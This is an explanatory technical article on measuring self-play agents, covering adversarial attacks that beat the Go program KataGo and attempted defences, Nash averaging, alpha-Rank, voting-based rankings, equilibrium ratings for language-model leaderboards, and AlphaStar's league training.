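The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Although these win rates are low, the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker's search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

People can use the weakness much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

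These wins show that the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to the network. Unlike the imaginary chess grandmaster in the previous section, KataGo has a general weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

### Do the wins depend on scoring rules?

Before the loop attack, Wang and colleagues found another way to beat KataGo. The attacker takes one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes, the attacker passes, and the game ends. The match used Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer scores the board as it stands. The scattered stones stop KataGo from scoring the area around them, so the attacker wins with its corner. The obvious objection is that two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win.

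Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. A version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in its training as any other set of rules, and they had turned off its options for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. That is a real mistake in the game KataGo was playing, but the objection does limit what the mistake shows, because KataGo misjudged when to stop rather than being outplayed on the board. The attack also fails when KataGo searches a little, with its win rate falling to 15% at 8 visits and the exploit no longer working by 32.

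The objection doesn't apply to the loop attack, because the attacker captures a large group during play and would also win under human scoring. Wang and colleagues found this attack by training against a version of KataGo patched so that it could not pass until passing was harmless. The passing attack lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The loop attack won 95.7% of its games at 4,096 visits with the patch and 97.3% without it.

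### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, won none of 400 against the newest network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training. It won 47% of its games against the newest network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops, but its win rate against the old KataGo dropped from 97% to 56%.

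Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for much longer. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

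The table gives the results for the loop attack trained against each program. The last column uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, so the original attack comes to 10% instead of 14%.

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search | Attacker's cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo 2022, no defence** | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
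| **KataGo, May 2023** | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds** | 59% | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| **Transformer** | not given | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The figures of 47% and 75% show that KataGo still had the weakness after almost a year and a half of training on loops, but the rise doesn't mean that it became easier to exploit between 2023 and 2024. Each figure is a lower bound from a different attacker, and Wang and colleagues had stopped training theirs early because of a conference deadline.

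Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use loops. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Because the attack depends on a particular rule, it invites an objection similar to the one about scoring. But KataGo had trained with that rule, and giving away the stones would have gained it nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

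The nine-round defence shows most clearly why results against past opponents can mislead. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds when given enough search, but it lost 59% of its games to the next attacker. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. In Miconi's terms, the defence made much more historical progress than global progress.

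This defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended network from 2022 won 66% of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. A developer who kept only the higher-rated network would have discarded the one better protected against known attacks.

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks are vulnerable because they learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups. If that were the whole explanation, a transformer should have avoided the problem. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, yet even with twice that many visits it lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. That attacker had used more than four times as much computation as its target. But the original attacker, with no further training, also won 2.5%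 of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, which suggests that the two kinds of network share the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also mention other work in which a hybrid of the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause. If an agent's only opponent has the same blind spot, that opponent may never exploit it. Methods that train a varied population, such as PSRO, might discover the loop attack and train agents to resist it, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them. Another option is to train against far more attacks. Their experiments give some hope for this, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

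The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the KataGo exploits among the imperfections of superhuman programs, but it cites the earlier work and does not test the exploits again. Because the May 2023 network looked safe against the old attacker, only newly trained attackers could show whether later networks are safer.

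### Why public play had not revealed the weakness

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Most people who play a strong program try to play well, and few spend thousands of games on strange positions hoping one will make it fail.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2, had a larger public trial. In April 2019 OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. That team may have found a repeatable weakness or may just have been very good, and we can't tell which from the totals. An opponent that would beat OpenAI Five in nearly every game could still exist despite its win rate, since KataGo also had an excellent record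 until someone trained an attacker against it.

A rating summarises an agent's results against the opponents it has met. KataGo's rating fairly summarised its games against people, other programs and its own earlier versions. Loops are rare in ordinary Go, and 56.6 million training games had not produced an opponent that built them on purpose. Nobody could have identified the attacker as dangerous from its rating either. Its rank of 17 kyu on KGS was accurate for the people it played there, but implied that it had no chance against KataGo.

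## What does Nash averaging measure?

An Elo rating depends on which matches the agents played, and exploitability depends on a single opponent that may be impossible to find. Nash averaging uses a table of results between known agents and weights the opponents by solving a game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al.) proposed it, largely because adding a second copy of one agent can change the other agents' average scores or Elo ratings.

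### From a table of results to a score

The method starts with the log-odds of each agent beating each other agent. Take the three checkpoints from the earlier example of a cycle. Late beats middle in 80% of games, middle beats early in 80%, and early beats late in 65%. The log-odds are:

| | Late | Middle | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late** | 0 | 1.39 | −0.62 |
| **Middle** | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
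| **Early** | 0.62 | −1.39 | 0 |

Nash averaging uses a game in which two players each enter a team, a mixture of agents such as half late and half early. If one player gives agent i the weight p_i and the other gives agent j the weight q_j, the first player's payoff is the sum of p_i A_ij q_j over all pairs, where A is the table above. This is the expected log-odds of the first team beating the second. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so some team has a payoff of at least zero against every other team. In this example, that team is 41% late, 18% middle and 41% early.

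The last step is to score each agent against that team. The late agent gains about 0.25 from the team's share of the middle agent and loses about 0.25 to the team's share of the early agent, so it scores zero. The middle and early agents also score zero.

Every agent in the equilibrium mixture scores exactly zero against it. No agent can score above zero, because the mixture is unbeatable. The mixture also scores zero against itself, and that score is the weighted average of its members' scores, so none of them can score below zero either. Nash averaging therefore gives all the members the same rating. It places agents that lose to the mixture below them, ranked by how badly they lose.

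The weights don't rank the agents either, because in a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two. Middle's weight is low because early beats late only narrowly. If middle beat early more often, late's weight would rise and middle's would fall.

In a purely transitive population, where log-odds are differences in strength, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest agent, or splits it equally if several tie for first. If late had beaten early in 94% of games, the scores would have been 0 for late, −1.39 for middle and −2.77 for early. These are Elo ratings in units of log-odds, measured from the top agent. In a purely cyclic population, where every row of the table averages zero, all agents get equal weight and score zero. Most populations are between these two cases, and there is no simple formula for them.

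### Why the maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique

Some populations have more than one unbeatable mixture of agents. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, while A beats a third agent, C, in 90% of games and B beats C in 60%. Any mixture of A and B is unbeatable. But C scores −2.20 in log-odds against A alone and −0.41 against B alone, so its score depends on the mixture. Nash averaging uses the maximum-entropy mixture, here half A and half B, so C scores −1.30.

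Only one unbeatable team can have the highest entropy. If two different unbeatable teams both had it, any blend of them would also be unbeatable, and it would have higher entropy than either because entropy is strictly concave.

### What happens when someone adds a copy

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem of copies with another three-agent cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in about 99% of games. The log-odds are 4.6 either way, every row averages zero, and no agent looks better than the others. They then add a second copy of C:

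| | Plain average before | Plain average after | Nash average before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second copy of C** | – | 0 | 0 |

The plain averages now put B first and A last, although A still beats B in 99% of games. No agent's play has changed, but B has one more opponent that it beats and A has one more that it loses to. Elo ratings have the same fault. In a similar cycle with 90% win rates, adding a second copy of C puts B more than 120 points above A. That gap implies that B should beat A in more than two-thirds of their games, but A actually wins 90% of them.

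The Nash averages stay at zero when C is copied. Before the copy is added, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. Afterwards, A and B keep their weights, and the two copies of C can split the remaining third in any proportion without making the team beatable. The maximum-entropy rule gives each copy a sixth.

When a self-play run stalls for a while, it saves many nearly identical checkpoints, so an average over all checkpoints gives the most weight to the style the agent was stuck in.

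Exact ties are an exception to this invariance. Suppose a second copy of A is added to the earlier example, where A and B are evenly matched. Any mixture of the two copies and B is unbeatable, and the most even mixture gives each a third of the weight. The two copies of A together now have two thirds of the weight, where A alone had half, and C's score drops from −1.30 to −1.60. Measured win rates are rarely exactly 50%, so the exception seldom matters between two agents, but a similar problem occurs in games with more players.

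### A small change can move a score a long way

Another example in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* mixes a cycle with a ladder. In the cycle, player 1 beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3, and player 3 beats player 1, each with log-odds of 1. In the ladder, player 1 beats player 2 and player 2 beats player 3 with log-odds of 1, and player 1 beats player 3 with log-odds of 2. Balduzzi and colleagues multiply the ladder by a number ε and add it to the cycle:

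| ε | Equilibrium weights | Nash averages |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **0.25** | 0.42, 0.17, 0.42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **0.49** | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **0.51** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |
| **1** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −2, −1 |

At ε = ½, players 1 and 3 are evenly matched. Just below ½, player 3 has a slight edge over player 1, so the cycle is intact and all three players tie. Just above ½, player 1 beats both of the others and gets all the weight. As ε rises from 0.49 to 0.51, player 1's win rate against player 3 rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, and player 2's score falls from 0 to −1.51. Distinguishing either win rate from 50% would take roughly 40,000 games between players 1 and 3.

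Player 2 also ends up below player 3, although it beats player 3 in about 82% of their games. Once player 1 has all the weight, only results against player 1 count.

A noisy table can still yield an equilibrium team that is hard for the listed agents to beat, although the scores of individual agents are much less reliable. If every entry in the measured table is within some error of the true log-odds, a team that is unbeatable on the measured table can lose by at most that error on the true one.

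### Comparing sets of agents

Because the best agents tie, a Nash average can't show whether one training run produced better agents than another. For that purpose, Balduzzi and colleagues defined *relative population performance* in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It is the value of a game in which each side picks a mixture of agents from its own set and both choose optimally. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so this measure needs no entropy rule. In a transitive game, it is the difference in strength between the two sets' best agents.

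Rock-paper-scissors shows what it rewards. Suppose the opposing set contains all three moves:

| Agents kept | Best mixture | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | Always paper | −1 |
| **Rock and paper** | ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper | −⅓ |
| **Rock, paper and scissors** | Equal | 0 |

Rock loses to paper, but keeping it alongside paper still helps because rock beats scissors, which beats paper. A gain on this measure doesn't hide a loss to an older opponent in the comparison set, as a series of wins over predecessors can.

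Two sets of agents score zero against each other if both contain an unbeatable mixture, even if one would win far more from a weak opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measure *effective diversity*, the average amount that agents in the equilibrium win from each other, with losses counted as zero. It is ⅓ for rock-paper-scissors and zero when one agent dominates.

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" uses relative population performance to compare training methods in two strongly cyclic games. In its version of Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. In Differentiable Lotto, each player spreads one unit of resources over points on a plane to attract nine randomly placed customers, who mostly go to the nearest point. The methods are plain self-play, training against an equal mixture of past agents,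 PSRO, and the PSRO variant that trains each agent only against those it beats or ties.

With equal training budgets, the variant did best in both games, and the final self-play agent did worst. A single agent is at a severe disadvantage in Blotto because any fixed division of 10 coins among three areas loses to some other division. For example, 4-3-3 loses to 0-5-5.

When the researchers kept all of its checkpoints, self-play was still the worst method in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both standard PSRO and training against an equal mixture. Self-play had evidently found useful Blotto strategies during training, and much of its poor result came from discarding them. These budgets count only training, though, and leave out the matches needed to fill in the payoff matrix. PSRO, unlike self-play, needs this matrix during training.

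### The Atari re-evaluation

Nash averaging also works for agents that attempt tasks instead of playing one another. It sets up a game in which one player picks a mixture of agents and the other tries to pick the tasks on which those agents score worst, also as a mixture. In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Humans were counted as one of the agents and tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had looked better than humans partly because the benchmark contained more games that suited programs. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark two years later, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

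Their calculation used whichever equilibrium a standard solver returned, which may not have been the maximum-entropy one. The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect which agents can tie for first, but it can change the scores of agents outside the equilibrium.

A later Atari analysis shows how few games may decide such a result. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) computed Nash averages for eight learning programs on 54 games. Four programs tied for first, and the equilibrium used only four games (Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture). When they added human scores and a program that plays at random, there was again a four-way tie for first, and the equilibrium again used four games. However, humans replaced one of the tied programs, and Breakout was the only one of the original four games that remained.

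AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as using databases and shopping online, gave a similar result. Nash averaging put all the weight on two tasks, with 86.5% on shopping, the only task where GPT-4 was not first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Without rescaling, the Atari equilibrium would put all its weight on Skiing, where scores are large negative numbers.

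### Which opponents are missing?

Balduzzi and colleagues concede several of these points. They write that the method is "only as good as the data", that it takes an adversarial view, and that it takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to weight tasks differently. To address the dependence on data, they recommend including as many agents and tasks as possible, since copies and weak agents should do no harm.

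That answer helps only if the pool includes the important opponents. For example, in a Go pool of KataGo, human professionals and amateurs, KataGo would have all the weight. If we added the attacker from the previous section, which would presumably lose to professionals as it does to beginners, then KataGo, the professionals and the attacker would form a cycle and tie for first. Nash averaging could not have revealed this cycle before someone trained the attacker. In *Open-ended Learning*, Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest training against random mixtures of opponents, which should eventually uncover every cycle, though this could take a long time in Go.

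Including more agents also requires more games. A run with 64 checkpoints has 2,016 pairings, or about two million games at 1,000 games per pairing. A developer can compute Elo ratings from a small fraction of those games, but Nash averaging requires a result for every pairing. If the developer skips some pairings, their results have to be estimated, and a wrong estimate could create a false cycle or hide a real one.

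Noisy results are another problem, because Nash averaging and a related method called α-Rank both assume exact payoffs, as Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. They calculate how many games are enough for α-Rank to recover the correct ranking. With ten agents, 95% confidence and a smallest relevant gap of five percentage points in win rate, their formula gives about 7,200 games per pairing. Halving the gap quadruples that number. They propose playing more games only for comparisons whose confidence intervals still overlap. This saves games on easy comparisons, but no sampling scheme can settle an exact tie in finite time.

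*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. In the simplest case, everyone in a population starts with the same strategy, and occasionally a newcomer tries another one. The newcomer is more likely to take over if its strategy earns more. α-Rank orders the strategies by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run. The parameter α controls how strongly payoffs affect takeovers. When α is very large, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The late, middle and early checkpoints would then get a third each, instead of the 41%, 18% and 41% they get in the Nash equilibrium. α-Rank can handle games with many players and games that are not zero-sum, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and can conflict with one another.

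### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues prefer a method from voting theory, in which each task is a voter that ranks the agents by score and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores from different tasks don't need a common scale, every task counts, and a user can give some tasks more votes. On Atari, all nine voting rules they tried ranked the program Rainbow first. Adding humans and the random player barely changed the order of the original eight agents.

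The rule they recommend, *maximal lotteries*, is closely related to Nash averaging. For each pair of agents, it counts the tasks on which the first does better and subtracts the number on which the second does better. It then finds an equilibrium of the game with these differences as payoffs. The rule counts every task before solving the game, so an adversary can't discard most of them. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat, much as the spinning-top study does to form Nash clusters.

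Voting also works when a full payoff table would be too large to build. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy between 52,958 people, for which a full table would need more than 10^30 entries. They treated each game as a vote and predicted the order of finish in held-out games. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each player beats head to head, predicted better than Elo, while the Borda count, which awards points for each place in the ranking, predicted worse than Elo.

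The two approaches disagree about copied tasks. Under Nash averaging, a second copy of a task changes nothing. Lanctot and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because repeating a task is a natural way to give it more weight. Which view is right depends on whether the number of copies carries any information. For checkpoints saved at regular intervals, it carries very little because it mostly reflects how fast training was progressing at the time, which favours ignoring copies in self-play.

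However, neighbouring checkpoints are only near copies of each other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, but that a near copy can change the result no matter how close it is to the original. Nash averaging's error bound gives partial protection. A near copy changes the log-odds only slightly, so it can make the old equilibrium team only slightly beatable, but the scores of agents outside that team can still jump.

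*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, January 2026) directly compared the methods by testing how quickly they approach a correct ranking when results arrive one comparison at a time. The table shows the average error in identifying and ordering the top three of eight agents over 10,000 comparisons, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The synthetic data had 50 tasks with mostly similar rankings of the agents, and the Atari data had 57 games.

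| Method | Synthetic tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft Condorcet Optimization** | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| **Elo** | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| **Plain average score** | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| **Nash averaging** | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Elo did consistently well despite its known faults. The Nash averaging figures come from two slightly different versions of the method. One re-solves the whole game as data accumulate, and the other, used for Atari, updates its strategies after each comparison. Both did badly, which the researchers attribute to the adversarial choice of tasks.

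The test's design somewhat disadvantaged Nash averaging. For Atari, the "correct" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the rankings from individual games. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smoothed version of that disagreement, while Nash averaging looks for agents that perform well on the hardest mixture of games. The results are good evidence against using Nash averaging to find a consensus across tasks. They are much weaker evidence about its use on self-play checkpoints, where the opponents are other agents and the developer may want to know about a bad result against one of them.

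### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied equilibrium ratings to language models. Public leaderboards for these models often use Elo ratings computed from users' prompts. Anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times, so copies can affect these Elo ratings too.

To measure the effect, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. Its first place is somewhat suspect, because as the judge it may have favoured its own answers. The stability of its equilibrium rank is more convincing, because it comes from how the method handles copies and doesn't depend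 on the judge.

Their ratings come from a three-player game. Two players pick models, and the third picks a prompt and scores higher when one model's answer is clearly better than the other's. The third player gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails, which changes the incentive that caused problems on Atari. The ratings still depend heavily on the small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models.

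With three players, different equilibria can give the same model different ratings, and the maximum-entropy rule no longer protects against copies. If the options are B, nine copies of B and one other option, spreading weight evenly gives B and its copies ten elevenths of the weight, much as in the earlier example of agents that tie. Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that counts strategies with the same payoffs as a single strategy.

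Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium. They start from a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint plan from which no player gains by switching to one fixed strategy. A model's deviation rating is how much a player would gain by abandoning the plan and always choosing that model, so it is never above zero. Among the possible plans, the algorithm finds one that makes the largest gain as small as possible. It fixes that rating and repeats the procedure for the remaining models. Several plans may give the same ratings, but the ratings are unique, and adding copies of a model doesn't change them. Marris and colleagues show that their method generalises Nash averaging in two-player zero-sum games, apart from a constant.

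Marris and colleagues tried the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each was strong on different tasks, with Claude doing well at generating code and Gemini at summarising. A tie is a reasonable answer to which model is best overall, but it is little help in choosing a model for one task, such as summarising.

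More recent work tries to recover some of that detail. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that the standard lottery on pooled preferences chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and warns that this can hide large shortfalls for some groups of users. Its robust lotteries, which allow for differences between groups, had substantially better worst-case results. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the equilibrium vary with the kind of question. On RouterBench, a multi-domain dataset, its estimates largely matched the approximate true results for each domain, with reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doing better in mathematics.

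## How do the three measures track the same training run?

In a simple example game, every agent has a skill from 0 to 3 and a style, which is rock, paper or scissors. An agent's log-odds of winning are its skill minus its opponent's, plus 1 if its style beats the opponent's style or minus 1 if it loses to it. A self-play run produces six checkpoints. The agent gains skill up to checkpoint 3 and after that changes only its style.

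| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Style** | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper | scissors |
| **Chain rating** | 0 | 347 | 695 | 869 | 1042 | 1216 |
| **Average log-odds against all six, in Elo points** | −261 | −87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| **Nash average, in log-odds** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exploitability** | 0.482 | 0.453 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
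| **Lowest win rate against an earlier checkpoint** | – | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 27% |

Exploitability here is the best response's win rate minus one half.

The chain rating rises at every step because each checkpoint has the style that beats its predecessor's. This adds 174 points per step, and greater skill adds another 174 at each of the first two steps. From checkpoint 3 on, only the cycle of styles raises the rating, so checkpoint 6 is rated 521 points above checkpoint 3, although the two play identically. The rating rises half as fast after checkpoint 3, but a developer could easily mistake that for ordinary diminishing returns.

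The average against all six checkpoints stops rising when skill does. This pool contains two checkpoints of each style, so the effects of style cancel and the average depends only on skill. That balance is partly luck. If the run had ended at checkpoint 5, the pool would have had only one scissors player, and the last three checkpoints would have averaged 104, 69 and 139 points. Checkpoint 5 would have looked like the best so far, despite having the same skill as the other two. Even with all six checkpoints, a fitted Elo rating differs slightly from the average. It rates checkpoint 5 about 20 points lower than the other three at skill 2, because much of checkpoint 5's average comes from a lopsided result against checkpoint 1, and lopsided results add little to the total wins used to fit Elo.

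Nash averaging doesn't depend on that balance. Its equilibrium gives a third of the weight to each style at skill 2, splitting the scissors share between checkpoints 3 and 6. Against this mixture, the gains and losses from style cancel out regardless of which other agents are in the pool, so the first two checkpoints score −2 and −1 and the rest score zero. But the best agents in any pool score zero, so we can't tell from this result whether skill 2 is the limit.

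Only exploitability contains that information, because the best response to every checkpoint has skill 3, which the run never reached. It beats the last four checkpoints with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If skill 2 had been the limit, the best response could have gained only from style, and the exploitability of those checkpoints would have been 0.231. The other 0.150 of their exploitability comes from a stronger strategy that the run did not find.

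A developer who saw only the 0.381 could not make that split. Testing the equilibrium mixture instead of a single checkpoint would help. A skill-3 opponent wins 70% of its games against the mixture, which gives an exploitability of 0.204. If skill 2 were the highest skill possible, the mixture's exploitability would be zero. In a real game, though, someone has to find the skill-3 strategy first. If a trained attacker got stuck at skill 2, as the run did, the measured exploitability would be 0.231 for each of the last four checkpoints and zero for the mixture.

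The last row of the table shows the cycle using match results alone. Checkpoints 5 and 6 each lose 73% of their games against some earlier version. A value well below 50% in this row is the warning sign. The trend is misleading because the value also falls between checkpoints 2 and 3, when the agent is getting stronger.

### An unbeatable team of exploitable agents

In the six-checkpoint run, exploitability stops improving. In the disc game, it gets steadily worse. Exploitability there equals the agent's distance from the centre times the disc's radius, because the best response is on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from the agent.

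Suppose the radius is 2, the agent starts at distance 1 from the centre and the step size η is 0.1. Each step multiplies the agent's distance by √1.01, so exploitability grows by about 37% per turn, from 2 at the start to about 2.7 after one turn and 3.7 after two. The agent reaches the edge around step 140, where exploitability is at its maximum of 4. If the training algorithm moves the agent back to the edge whenever it steps outside the disc, the agent keeps circling there. Every checkpoint still beats the one before it, so the chain rating rises throughout.

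For the first half turn, the newest checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, and Nash averaging gives it all the weight. From step 32, the checkpoints surround the centre. Some mixture of them then plays as well as the agent at the centre, which no opponent can beat, and every checkpoint has a Nash average of zero. But each new checkpoint is easier to exploit than the last. A developer who plans to deploy only the newest agent needs to measure its exploitability, because the Nash averages don't show this decline.

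### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind applied several of these measures to one large training run. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned by *league training*. Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each of the game's three playable factions, or races. They started from networks trained to imitate human games. Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

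The three *main agents* were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.

The algorithm favoured past players that the agent found hard to beat. It picked each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive constant. With p = 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent it always beats never comes up. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because maximising the average win rate in a game with many cycles might produce agents that are easy to exploit.

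The other nine agents were *exploiters*, approximate best responses that served as training partners. Three main exploiters targeted only the current main agents. Each joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, and then restarted from the imitation network. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league.

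DeepMind ran smaller experiments, with one race on one map, to find out which parts of this system mattered. One experiment left out the exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. It measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
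|---|---|---|
| **All past versions equally** | 1143 | 69% |
| **Past versions, favouring difficult ones** | 1273 | 70% |
| **Current version only (plain self-play)** | 1519 | 46% |
| **Half current, half difficult past versions** | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play had an Elo rating at least 246 points higher than either method that uses only past versions, but it was also the most forgetful method. On average, its current agent lost more than half its games to at least one of its earlier versions. Mixing in past opponents removed this weakness and raised the rating by 21 points. That lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of games against plain self-play, so the Elo ratings barely reflect the difference between an agent that forgets and one that doesn't.

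The worst win rate also depends on how often the developer saves a copy of the agent. The full league saved a copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps. At that rate, each of these shorter runs of 10 billion steps would have produced only about five past versions. If the developer had saved copies every few minutes, each agent would have faced a nearly identical past version of itself, and its worst win rate could hardly have exceeded 50%. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing these four methods, but not for comparing AlphaStar with other programs.

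Another experiment added the exploiters and measured the main agent's Elo rating and the whole league's relative population performance. The latter is a win rate, so 50% means two leagues are even.

| League | Elo rating of main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agents only** | 1540 | 6% |
| **With main exploiters** | 1693 | 35% |
| **With league exploiters as well** | 1824 | 62% |

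Elo and relative population performance both improved, but neither clearly shows that the main agent became harder to exploit. Of the 57 agents in the Elo test set, 20 were league exploiters from full league training, so a main agent that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. Relative population performance measures the whole league, and adding agents can never lower it, so some of its rise from 6% to 62% may come from the exploiters themselves and not from a better main agent.

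During the 44-day run, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, although each new one started from the same imitation network. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out agents that DeepMind had trained to follow particular human strategies. The Nash equilibrium of the league put little weight on old players, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies.

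The league contained many cycles, but almost all of them involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors triples in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million with at least one exploiter and about 200 made up only of main agents. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because far more of the possible triples include an exploiter. If main agents made up only a sixth of the 900 players, about 0.04% of their triples would be cycles, compared with 2.5% of the others, which is still a difference of about 70 times. So the same training run could look highly cyclic or almost transitive, depending on which agents a researcher included in the table.

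AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the public StarCraft II ladder. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. The main exploiters come closer to measuring this, but each had a limited training budget, so their declining success shows only that weaknesses became harder to find within that budget.

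### Attacking the highest-rated agent

An agent can have a high Elo rating within its training league and still lose to a new opponent trained to beat it. *FightLadder* (2024) describes a benchmark based on the video game Street Fighter and a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-rated Street Fighter agent from each of several training methods, froze each one and trained an attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker trained against the league agent won 94% of the time from either side. Almost all the selected agents were still harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, so multi-agent training had helped.

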